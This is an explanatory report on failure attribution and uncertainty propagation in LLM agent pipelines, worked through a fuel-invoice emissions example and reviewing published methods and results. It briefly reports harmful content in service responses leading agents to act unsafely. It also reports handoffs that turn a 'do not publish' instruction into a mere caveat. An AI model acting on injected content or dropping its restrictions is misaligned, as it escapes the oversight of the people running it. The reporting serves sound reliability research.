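To label failures, the firm runs the agent on jobs with known answers and keeps the runs that got them wrong. Someone reads each failed run from the beginning and marks the earliest step whose mistake led to the wrong total. A second person independently labels some of the same runs to check whether the two sets of labels agree. If the invoice search is the marked step in 15 of 30 failed runs, it accounts for half of the failures.

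*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind and covers seven systems in which several agents divide up a task. The team developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST, from 150 runs and applied it to more than 1,600. Annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. About 32% of the failures arose between agents, for example when one ignored another's input. Another 9% were checks that approved a wrong result. MAST labels describe a whole run rather than a single step, so they are more useful for listing sources of uncertainty than for estimating each step's contribution.

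MAST's list of 14 kinds of failure has held up better than its percentages for how often each occurs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to three newer models and found consistently fewer failures in Gemini-3-Flash than in the other two. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that three of the 14 kinds, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. A firm therefore has to count failures in its own pipeline.

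Experts often disagree about which step to blame. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 runs. Of the steps flagged by at least one expert, only 16% were flagged by all three, and 56% were flagged by just one. If the emissions agent can't read a scan and estimates the litres from the price, one person might blame the failed reading and another the decision not to ask the accountant.

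Reading logs is also slow, taking about half an hour for each of the longer runs in that study, so developers would like a model to do it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which people have marked one decisive step per run. Its short logs average 9 steps and its long ones 29. The table shows how often a model named the right agent and the right step.

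| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 13% | 46% | 0% |

This is a large improvement on earlier models, whose accuracy *AgenTracer* described as generally below 10%. But even the best models name the wrong step in most long logs. The long-log percentages are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a very small test set, so differences between the leading models mean little. Accuracy also depends on the search method. In tests for *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna picked the right step in only 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the data, when it went through each log one step at a time. *FALAT* (2026), which searches a log by following how its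 steps depend on one another, found the exact step in 29% of long logs. It came within five steps in 53%, but a window that wide covers more than a third of an average long log.

Some of these wrong answers may be reasonable, since Who&When accepts only one step per run and experts often name several. A judge may also do better if it can investigate. *Verifying the Verifiers* let a model run code and tests while diagnosing failed software tasks. Its labels reached a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.93 between people. But that study sorted failures by type, which is easier than finding the step where they began.

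Even labels that everyone agrees on don't establish cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone reading a finished log can't tell a mistake that caused the failure from one that occurred in the same run. In their example from security testing, harmful content led an agent to act unsafely in 9,199 runs. The content had arrived in a service's response in 85% of those runs, but 85% of the test tasks used that route in the first place, so the figure doesn't show that the route is especially dangerous. Similarly, if 90% of the firm's invoices come from one supplier, about 90% of the misreadings will too, even if that supplier's layout is no harder to read than the others.

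### Giving one step the right answer

Oracle replacement tests a step by replacing its output with the correct one. The firm first runs the agent on jobs with known answers and records how often the total is right. It then reruns the jobs with the correct output supplied for one step. For the invoice search, this is a complete set of invoices that the accountant has put together. The agent completes the later steps as usual. The rise in the success rate is roughly the most the firm could gain by improving the search alone. The firm repeats the test for each of the other steps.

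Suppose the agent gets 70 of 100 jobs right, but would get 82 right with perfect retrieval and 74 with perfect arithmetic. Retrieval therefore accounts for 12 percentage points in the budget and arithmetic for 4. The firm might still fix the arithmetic first, because ordinary code would gain nearly all of the 4 points, while no search tool is likely to find every invoice.

The two gains add up to 16 points, but the agent fails on 30 jobs. Some of the difference comes from steps the firm hasn't tested yet, such as reading the litres. Some may come from jobs where retrieval and arithmetic both went wrong, because fixing only one of them leaves the total wrong. The table shows one breakdown that fits the numbers.

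| What went wrong | Jobs | Right with perfect retrieval | Right with perfect arithmetic | Right with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Retrieval only | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Arithmetic only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Retrieval and arithmetic | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Something else | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 74 | 91 |

Fixing both steps at once gains 21 points here, 5 more than the sum of the separate gains. Gains can also overlap. Suppose the search returns a supplier's annual summary along with its invoices, and the agent adds the summary's total to the invoice amounts. Either perfect retrieval or perfect arithmetic would prevent the double-counting, so the same job counts towards both gains. If all 30 failures were like this, each fix would gain 30 points, and the separate gains would add up to 60 points when the shortfall is only 30.

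The firm can find out by testing both fixes together. To divide the joint gain between them, it can average each fix's gain over the two possible orders. In the table, fixing retrieval adds 12 points if the firm does it first and 17 if it does it second (from 74 to 91), an average of 14.5. Fixing arithmetic adds an average of 6.5, so the two averages add up to the joint gain of 21. These averages are known as Shapley values. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool that reruns an agent with one step changed, estimates them for steps that interact. Ten steps have 1,024 possible combinations of fixes, so a firm would normally test only a sample.

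Detecting a small gain takes many jobs. If the firm used a separate set of 100 jobs for each test, the difference between 70% and 74% would have a standard error of about 6 points. Getting it down to 2 points would take about 1,000 jobs in each set. Using the same jobs in both tests helps, because then neither test has more hard jobs than the other.

Some of the 30 failed jobs would succeed on a second attempt even without the correction. If the agent had a 70% chance of success on every job, about 21 of them would. If the firm reruns only the failed jobs to save money, it should therefore run them both with and without the correction and compare the results.

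ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise, tests coding agents on a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the benchmark restored correct code before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. ChainSWE attributes 48% of the failures on later bugs to what the agents inherited from their earlier work. This is good evidence that early errors do damage later, but restoring the code replaces all the earlier changes together, so it doesn't show which one was harmful.

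Developers can also test a suspected step in a single failed run. *DoVer* (2025) edits that step, continues the run from there and compares the outcome with the original. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) changes the step's input instead. If the run now succeeds, the change was enough to correct the outcome, but the error may have begun elsewhere. For example, giving the emissions agent the right total just before it writes its report would make every failed run succeed, even though the report-writing step didn't cause the error.

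### Planting a known error

Fault injection starts from jobs that the agent got right. The firm changes one step's output in a known way and lets the later steps continue, then compares their outputs and the final total with those from an unchanged rerun. Suppose it changes 140 litres to 740 on one invoice in each of 50 runs, and the total is wrong in 40. The later steps therefore pass on 80% of these errors. If the agent makes this kind of misreading in 10% of ordinary jobs, these misreadings will lead to a wrong total in about 8% of jobs.

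The 10% has to come from other evidence, such as hand-checked invoices, because planted errors don't show how often the agent makes them itself. *Who&When Pro* has the same limit. Each of its 12,326 failed runs is identical to a successful run until the step where its developers injected an error. They know where each failure began, which is rarely certain when people label natural failures, but the mix of errors depends on what they chose to inject.

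It also helps to include a test with no errors. In the planted-error experiment from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accuracy at the hundredth turn was below its initial level even when the history contained only correct answers, so the length of the history caused part of the decline. Ordinary logs would have shown only the combined effect of length and past mistakes. The effect of past mistakes may matter less for current agents, most of which reason before they answer.

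Planting an error in a team of agents can show which ones adopt it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) put an error into the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. When the agents worked in a chain, the share rose in steps as each agent in turn received the error. This measures how widely an error spreads, but not whether it changes the final result, because an agent may repeat a false claim that has no effect on that result.

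Removing a step's output altogether is sometimes also worthwhile. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of about 10,000 runs in which a badly specified plan did more harm than no plan.

### Making reruns comparable

Replacing an output or planting an error midway through a run only gives a fair comparison if nothing else changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restored runs match the originals in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states partway through a task, restored each one, and had the same scripted agent continue. The restored run diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The tools failed at different moments because the saved states didn't include the state of the random number generator. Once it was included, all 24 runs matched.

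Copies restored from the same save always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have hidden the problem. The final results didn't differ either, because the script kept retrying failed tools. Nobody has measured whether such differences would change how a language model behaves in the script's place.

The firm may be unable to replay a run exactly if it rents the model from a provider, since the same input can produce different outputs. It can instead run the changed and unchanged versions several times each and compare their success rates. It also needs to keep any outside data the same across runs. If the publisher updates the emission factor between runs, the firm might mistake the resulting change for an effect of the planted error.

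### How many errors a check catches

The 20% of planted misreadings that never reached the total are an example of error absorption. A later step may notice an odd figure, or a coordinating agent may send work back. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Errors in the run records were amplified 17.2 times in teams of independent agents whose work nobody checked, and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator that checked the work.

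These figures don't mean that teams failed 17 times as often as single agents. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so that would require a single agent that fails less than 6% of the time. On these benchmarks, Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Success depended heavily on the task. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, while independent agents did 70% worse on a planning task. The ranking of team designs stayed consistent when the researchers tried newer models, so it is better supported than the exact amplification figures.

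*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of a checker. If a job has n independent parts, each wrong with probability p, and a single surviving error spoils the result, the chance of failure is at most np. A checker that catches a share d of the errors reduces this limit to n(1 − d)p. Reducing Kim and colleagues' figure from 17.2 to 4.4 would take a checker that catches about 74% of errors, although they were not measuring quite the same thing. For 100 invoices, each with a 1% chance of a misreading, such a checker would reduce the chance of at least one uncorrected misreading from 63% to 23%.

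A check may also test the wrong thing. In *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, Pandey (2026) describes a commercial system that matched a client to a nearly identical record belonging to someone else. The next steps fetched the wrong profile and applied risk rules to it, yet each step passed its validation. The problem affected a whole group of similar clients and took several days to detect. Likewise, a rule that the litres must be positive would accept both 140 and 740. To catch the misreading, the check has to compare the figure with other evidence, such as the delivery note or the amount paid.

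Reviews can also introduce errors. In one of the forecasting cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticised one another's work abandoned a correct minority view. The firm should therefore measure how often a reviewer makes a correct figure wrong, as well as how often it catches a wrong one. Suppose the agent misreads 5 of 100 invoices, and a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong figures but changes 2% of the right ones. The reviewer removes three errors but adds about two, so the total falls only from five to about four.

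Whether a reviewer catches a wrong figure can also depend on where the figure appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers showed models a wrong claim in a maths or logic problem, using identical wording but presenting it either as part of the model's own thinking or as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it wasn't presented as their own thinking. The emissions agent might therefore catch more misreadings if it received the litres as a tool's output, but the firm would need to check that this didn't also make it reject more correct figures.

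### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 20% of misreadings. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 12%. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing.

Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to the last case than two different models are. When In and colleagues asked models which steps had caused a failure, repeated answers from one model disagreed much less than answers from different models did. The repeated answers may have agreed because they shared errors or because they were right. But combining different models gave better results than asking one model repeatedly. The researchers scored how well each ranking of steps matched the experts', with 1 as a perfect match. On long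 runs, the best single model scored 0.44 when asked three times, while the best group of three models, asked once each, scored 0.50. On short runs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.82.

In and colleagues recommend mixing models from different families. However, a group of only OpenAI models scored 0.48 on long runs, so most of the improvement on those runs didn't require a second company's model. Models from different companies may also share errors, because they learn from much of the same text.

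*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found a related limit on voting. Larger models could carry out many more steps than smaller ones, and combining several parallel answers from a smaller model didn't match that. More capable reviewers may also agree too readily. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. Larger models usually make fewer mistakes to begin with, so a group of them could still be more accurate overall.

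The firm can measure how much two models' errors overlap by using invoices that the accountant has already read. If each model misreads 5% of the invoices and their errors are independent, the second will misread about 5% of the ones the first got wrong. If it misreads half of them instead, its agreement with the first is much weaker evidence that a figure is right. Planted errors are a poor substitute for this test because a reviewer can easily catch 740 on a clean scan that shows 140, but on the smudged invoice it may misread the same digit and approve the mistake.

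## Propagation scores designed for language-model agents

Replacing a step's output or planting an error requires jobs with known answers. When the emissions agent works on this year's invoices, the firm doesn't know the correct answer and usually has only one run. The firm can still collect a signal from each step, such as the model's token probabilities or its stated confidence. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several formulas that combine these signals into one score for the whole run.

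Most tests of these formulas use AUROC, so they show only how well a score ranks runs. An uncertainty budget requires the probability that a run failed, or a breakdown of the uncertainty by source.

### Mean, root mean square and maximum

Suppose the agent does three jobs of four steps each, and every step gets an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The table shows three ways to combine the scores. The root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the average squared score, so it gives more weight to large scores than the mean does.

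| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoices | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Read the litres | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Look up the factor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Multiply | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Mean** | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| **RMS** | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| **Maximum** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

For run C, the squares are 0.01, 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01. Their average is 0.1675, and the square root of that is 0.41.

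With time to recheck only one run, the firm would choose run A by the mean, run B by RMS and run C by the maximum. None of these rules is right for every pipeline. Most step scores aren't probabilities, but if these were probabilities of independent errors and each run needed all four steps, the chance of at least one error would be 89% for A, 90% for B and 85% for C, so the order would hardly matter.

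The number of steps also affects the result. If run C had 12 more steps, each scoring 0.1, its mean would fall to 0.14 and its RMS to 0.22, although the doubtful litres figure would be just as likely to make the total wrong. The maximum would stay at 0.8, but in a longer run the maximum is more likely to come from a step that doesn't matter.

### Weighting the steps

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, started from RMS and gave each step a weight:

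U = √((1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²)

Here N is the number of steps, Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, calculated from its token probabilities, and Wᵢ is the step's weight. The weights depend on how far the run has drifted from the question and how poorly each action matches what the agent got back. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved condition from observed data, uses these two distances to estimate whether the run is on track, moderately off or far off. It learns from runs that people have labelled.

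Across three models and three question-answering datasets, SAUP's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.81. It averaged 0.07 higher than unweighted RMS, with most of the gain coming from one dataset, StrategyQA. When Zhao and colleagues used the two distances directly as weights, without the hidden Markov model and the labels it needs, AUROC was only about 0.01 lower on average, so a firm could probably skip the labelling.

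SAUP's weights multiply each step's uncertainty before squaring, as sensitivity coefficients do in the law of propagation of uncertainty. But a SAUP weight measures how far the run seems to have strayed, so it could be high at a step that has no effect on the total, where a sensitivity coefficient would be zero.

### RMS and the rule from metrology

Metrology's rule for combining unrelated errors takes the square root of the sum of their squared contributions. This is similar to RMS, so readers could mistake tests of RMS for tests of the rule. The results of those tests seem to conflict.

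Zhao and colleagues found that RMS had a higher AUROC than the mean in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.015 on average. In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite. They took seven methods designed for single answers and combined each method's step scores using both RMS and the mean. On tasks in a Linux operating system, RMS did worse than the mean for all seven, by 0.004 to 0.021. On StrategyQA, however, RMS did slightly better for six of the seven. The two studies therefore mostly agree about question answering, and the differences are nearly always small.

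Neither study tests the law of propagation. The law squares standard deviations because the variances of unrelated errors add up. The studies combined entropies and similar scores, and the entropies of independent choices add up without squaring. RMS also divides by the number of steps. Under the law, four unrelated contributions of 0.2 tonnes combine to 0.4 tonnes and sixteen to 0.8, while the RMS is 0.2 in both cases. AUROC couldn't detect this kind of error in size, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged.

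### Looking for the worst steps

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, argue that averages hide the few moments that ruin a run, such as when an agent starts to loop. These moments can occur while the model's token probabilities are high. TRACER therefore calculates up to four signals at each step and keeps only the largest:

- how improbable the model found its own words, ignoring common and numeric ones
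- how closely the agent's message repeats one of its recent messages
- how much a tool's output differs in meaning from the action that produced it
- how much the user's reply differs in meaning from the agent's message

The score for the run combines the average of the worst steps with the single worst step:

score = (1 − w) × (average of the worst K steps) + w × (worst step)

With K = 2 and w = 0.5, runs A, B and C score 0.50, 0.68 and 0.63. B ranks first and A last, an order that none of the three simpler rules produced.

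TRACER needs only one run and a model that compares the meanings of the messages. Tayebati and colleagues report that it improved AUROC by up to 37% over other methods on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. A reviewer can also start by looking where the signal is largest. But a difference in meaning isn't always a problem. If the emissions agent asks for a diesel factor and gets back a bare "2.7", the request and reply may have little in common even though the lookup worked.

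Tayebati and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability of failure, assuming that the chance of a breakdown at each step is at most c times the step's score. They don't estimate c. Suppose c is 1, runs have an average score of 0.6, K is 2, w is 0.5, and the steps outside the worst two contribute nothing. The limit on the share of runs that fail is then 1 × 2 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 240%. The derivation supports emphasizing the worst steps, but it doesn't turn the score into a probability.

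### Doubt inherited from earlier decisions

The emissions agent can multiply with near certainty even when it has guessed the litres. Duan and colleagues designed UProp for this problem. It gives each step its own uncertainty plus whatever it inherits from earlier decisions:

step total = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The first term is the entropy of decision yₜ once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is the mutual information between yₜ and those decisions, which measures how much knowing them reduces the uncertainty about yₜ. UProp then adds up the step totals.

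This sum counts shared uncertainty more than once. By the chain rule for entropy, the uncertainty of a whole sequence of decisions is already the sum of the first terms:

H(y₁, …, yₙ) = H(y₁) + H(y₂ | y₁) + … + H(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the agent is equally likely to read the smudged figure as 140 or 740, and two later steps copy whatever it read. The reading has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the whole run, because the reading completely determines the later steps. UProp's sum adds another bit of inherited uncertainty for each copy, for a total of 3 bits.

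Duan and colleagues define a run's uncertainty as the entropy of its whole sequence of decisions and try to prove that their estimate converges to it. Their proof treats that entropy as the sum of the individual decisions' entropies, H(yₜ). This holds only if the decisions are independent, which would mean that no step inherits uncertainty from earlier steps.

They then adjust for the length of the run, which changes what the score means. If aₜ is a step's own uncertainty and bₜ is what it inherits, the final score for a run is

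Σ(aₜ + bₜ) / Σ(1 + bₜ/aₜ)

Since aₜ + bₜ equals aₜ(1 + bₜ/aₜ), this is a weighted average of the steps' own uncertainties. The double counting changes the weights without inflating the score, but it can move the score in the wrong direction. Suppose reading the litres has an uncertainty of 1 and the multiplication has 0.1. If the multiplication inherits nothing, the score is 1.1/2, or 0.55. If it inherits 1 from the reading, the score falls to 2.1/12, or about 0.18, so the confident step's dependence on the doubtful one makes the run look safer.

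Mutual information is also hard to measure, so UProp approximates it by how much the alternatives at an earlier step differ from the decision the agent followed. A later step therefore inherits the same amount of uncertainty whether or not it uses that decision.

Despite these problems, UProp ranked runs better than the adapted single-answer methods. Averaged over five models, its AUROC was 2.3 to 9.2 points higher on the operating-system tasks and 3.5 to 11 points higher on StrategyQA, where a point is 0.01. The smaller figure in each range is more informative because it compares UProp with averaged predictive entropy, which was the strongest competitor and uses the same signal for each step. Removing the inherited term lowered UProp's AUROC by 4 to 7 points on the operating-system tasks, so the term helps with ranking even though the theory behind it is flawed.

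The method takes a lot of compute. By default, it runs each task ten times and samples ten decisions at every step, which comes to 2,000 samples for a 20-step task.

### Links between steps

UProp treats a run as a single sequence, but the step that matters most to the current one may not be the one just before it. The emissions agent might repeat a failed search from several steps earlier. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, propose a method called RUPA that represents a run as a graph. Its links join the current step to earlier ones that, for example, it repeats, continues or offers an alternative to, or that returned an error. RUPA finds these links by comparing texts and looking for cue words such as "instead" or "timeout". With the default settings, a step's score is

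Rₜ = Uₜ + 0.7Gₜ + 0.3mₜ

Uₜ is the step's own uncertainty. Gₜ is a weighted average of the scores of the linked steps, with a penalty for drifting from the original goal. mₜ is an average of all earlier scores that gives more weight to recent ones. Links are strongest for repetition and weakest for simple succession. RUPA adjusts the weights using unlabelled runs, so nobody has to mark which runs failed.

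RUPA's scores can't be probabilities, because they have no upper limit. If every step has an uncertainty of 0.1 and there is no goal penalty, the first step scores 0.1, the second scores 0.2 and the third scores between 0.2 and 0.3. RUPA's scores therefore partly reflect the step number, which by itself predicted success better than the agents' stated confidence did in Lin and colleagues' household tasks. But length can't explain all of RUPA's advantage, because RUPA also did better when Ma and colleagues gave every method the same number of opening steps.

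They compared RUPA with the earlier methods on six open models and three benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.64 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 |
| UProp | 0.66 |
| SAUP | 0.67 |
| TRACER | 0.67 |
| RUPA | 0.71 |

UProp, SAUP and TRACER improved on entropy by only about 0.03, much less than the largest gains in their own papers. Ma and colleagues wrote their own versions of SAUP and UProp because they found no official code, which may have put both methods at a disadvantage. RUPA had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, though in one of those 14 it scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

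The links themselves seem to matter. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, RUPA's AUROC was 0.718 with the real graph, 0.681 with random links and 0.678 with no graph. Ma and colleagues write that they aggregate the step scores into a score for the run, but they don't say how. The choice of aggregation method can change the ranking, as runs A, B and C show.

### Errors received from other agents

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, take a different approach and define their score as a probability from the start. They consider teams of agents that pass messages to one another. An agent's output is wrong if the agent makes a mistake of its own or accepts a wrong message. If these events are independent, the probability that the output is wrong is

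r = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − a₁r₁)(1 − a₂r₂) …

where u is the agent's own chance of a mistake, r₁ is the chance that the first incoming message is wrong, and a₁ is the chance that the agent accepts it if so.

In one of their cases, three agents work out how many hours each member of a team of painters worked, and a fourth writes the final answer. The fourth agent has an uncertainty of 10%. The maths, science and code agents have uncertainties of 20%, 30% and 5%, and the fourth agent reports relying on their messages with weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. This gives

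r = 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.47

The final answer was wrong because the fourth agent gave little weight to the agent that was right and followed the two that had needlessly divided the hours among the painters.

This formula comes closest to an uncertainty budget. Setting the science agent's uncertainty to zero would lower the result from 47% to 27%, and doing the same for the maths agent would lower it to 35%, so the firm would check the science agent's answer first. The contributions don't add up to the total, but they are in the same unit and have a clear meaning.

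The independence assumption is questionable, though, because the maths and science agents made the same mistake. If accepted errors from the maths agent occurred only alongside accepted errors from the science agent, the result would be 35%, the same as if the maths agent had sent nothing.

The agents report the acceptance weights themselves, and Liu and colleagues found that these reports were informative. When an incoming message was wrong, agents repeated its error 5% of the time if they had reported very low reliance on it and 97% of the time if they had reported very high reliance. However, setting every weight to 1 lowered AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.044, so most of the benefit comes from including the other agents' uncertainty rather than from weighting it.

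The method adds little time to a run. On medical questions answered by a chain of four agents, it raised the AUROC of a token-probability score from 0.754 to 0.842, while the time per question rose from 1.1 to 1.3 seconds. Liu and colleagues' own version of UProp took 11.3 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.650.

However, they tested only how well the score ranks outputs and how useful it is for rejecting them, not whether outputs with a score of 47% are wrong 47% of the time. The formula uses each agent's probability of making a mistake, which they estimated from token probabilities or the agent's stated uncertainty. Both can be badly calibrated. If the estimate for one agent is too low, the scores for every later agent will also be too low.

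### Feeding doubt back to the agent

All of these methods score a run without changing it, whereas *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own uncertainty to change what it does. At each step, the agent states its confidence and explains what it is unsure about. Both stay in its memory, so when the emissions agent reaches the multiplication, it can still see that the litres figure came from a smudged scan.

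If the confidence is below a threshold, typically 0.8 to 0.95, the agent sets the action aside and makes three new attempts that address its stated doubts. Each option's score is the total confidence from the attempts in which the agent chose it, divided by the total number of attempts. If the agent reads 140 litres in two attempts, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and 740 in the third, with a confidence of 0.9, the scores are 0.5 and 0.3, so it enters 140.

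The table shows success rates on 140 household tasks in ALFWorld and 140 online shopping tasks.

| Agent | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Doubt kept in memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Extra attempts only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |
| Vote over six samples at each step | 69.5% | 37.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the extra attempts. Keeping the uncertainty in memory adds only about two points on its own, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 140 tasks. The full system beat simple voting by five or six points, but that gap is also uncertain with samples of this size.

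Extra attempts can make an agent's confidence less trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones, because the agent's own reasoning had reinforced a bad plan. So the firm should be wary if the agent becomes much more confident in a doubtful litres figure after rereading the same scan.

Zhang and colleagues also checked calibration, so their results show whether the best way to rank runs is also the best way to estimate probabilities. They used the last step's confidence, the mean confidence and the minimum confidence as three estimates of the chance of success. The results below are for the full system on the household tasks.

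| Confidence used | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.174 | 0.968 |
| Mean of all steps | 0.162 | 0.905 |
| Minimum of all steps | 0.093 | 0.791 |

Ranking the scores by calibration reverses their order by AUROC, with the last step's confidence going from best to worst and the minimum from worst to best. On the shopping tasks, however, the last step did best on both measures. Its AUROC may be high because an agent close to finishing can often see whether the task has worked. The last step's confidence helps when reviewing finished runs but comes too late to warn of an early mistake.

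No general principle explains why taking the minimum confidence works well for calibration. If each step's confidence were its true chance of being right, the chance that every step was right could be no higher than the minimum, and could be much lower. Zhang and colleagues also suggest multiplying the confidences, which gives the correct chance only if each confidence is conditional on the earlier steps being right.

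### Turning a ranking into a probability

The table sets out what each method requires and what the firm could put in its budget.

| Method | Main requirements | Probability of failure | Breakdown by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | Token probabilities, and labelled runs for the learned weights | No | A weighted score for each step |
| TRACER | Token probabilities and text comparisons | No | The worst steps and their largest signals |
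| UProp | About 100 samples per step | No | Own and inherited uncertainty, with double counting |
| RUPA | Token probabilities and unlabelled runs | No | Own and inherited scores for each step |
| PropUQ-MAS | An error estimate for each agent and a weight for each message | By definition, but with untested calibration | Yes, by agent |
| Agentic Uncertainty Quantification | Stated confidence and extra attempts | An estimate, with errors of 0.09 to 0.22 | A stated confidence and reason for each step |

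The firm can turn any of these scores into a probability by checking past cases, as with stated confidence, without relying on the theory behind the score. Suppose it scores 200 runs with known results, and the total was wrong in 30 of the 100 runs with the highest scores and 10 of the other 100. A new run that scores in the upper half then has about a 30% chance of being wrong, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

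Because the firm has few past years to test on, it may be able to do this only for single steps, such as reading an invoice. It would have to repeat the count after any change to the agent, including feeding uncertainty back into the agent's decisions. Conformal methods also use labelled cases, but they can guarantee an error rate under stated assumptions.

Even a well-calibrated 30% doesn't measure the size of the error in tonnes, so the firm's budget still needs a separate row for each kind of mistake.

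## Passing uncertainty from one step to the next

Later steps in a pipeline can use an estimate of a step's uncertainty only if they receive it with the step's result. When the emissions agent reads the smudged invoice, its model may assign almost equal probability to 140 and 740 litres. The multiplication takes a single number, so the agent passes on only 140.

### How doubt disappears at a handoff

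Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe an agent choosing between three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%. In both cases it sends the first query, so the search tool receives identical text, and no later step can tell from that text alone whether the choice was confident or nearly a tie. A later step can still check other evidence, such as the original scan, but that produces a new estimate instead of recovering the first one. Shi and colleagues call this "confidence laundering" because an uncertain decision becomes a tidy query or table entry that later steps rely on too heavily.

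Standard message formats do little to prevent this. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) points out that many protocols define only a minimal structure for messages between agents. In A2A, for example, a message consists of a role, the message parts and metadata. A developer could put a probability in the metadata, but another developer's agent would have no agreed way to interpret it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, lets a tool's server ask a person for input, but according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), it has no built-in way to refer a decision to a person when confidence is low.

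Tools can also hide problems. In a commercial system that Pandey describes, the customer profile service began to time out, and the system filled the gaps with cached or default values. These had the right format, so the next step applied its rules with full confidence and wrongly approved some requests, while the logs showed no failures.

Uncertainty expressed in words can be lost when another model rewrites the message. In an example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), repeated paraphrasing of a medical report changed "There could be tiny pleural effusions" to "may be present" and then to "are present". *Lost Before Translation* (2026) followed information through 100 AI-to-AI handoffs. Hedged language had a half-life of one handoff, while the factual claims it qualified often survived. Asking the last model in the chain to write for a human reader recovered almost none of what had been lost.

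Restrictions can weaken in the same way. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests handoffs in which a summary drops fields or turns an instruction to stop into a caveat. For example, "Don't publish until the accountant has checked this invoice" could become "the accountant may wish to check one invoice". A separate field that ordinary code copies unchanged is therefore a safer place for the doubt.

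### Keeping track of what a score means

A number that code copies exactly can still mislead if a later step uses it for the wrong purpose. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing each uncertainty signal by what it is about, how it is used, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. The table traces the doubt about the smudged digit through the fuel example.

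| Signal | About | Use | Available in | Whose doubt | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie between 1 and 7 | One digit | Choosing what to write | The model | The model's | The model |
| 80% for 140 litres, 20% for 740 | One invoice | Deciding whether to fetch the delivery note | The pipeline's records | The model's | The pipeline |
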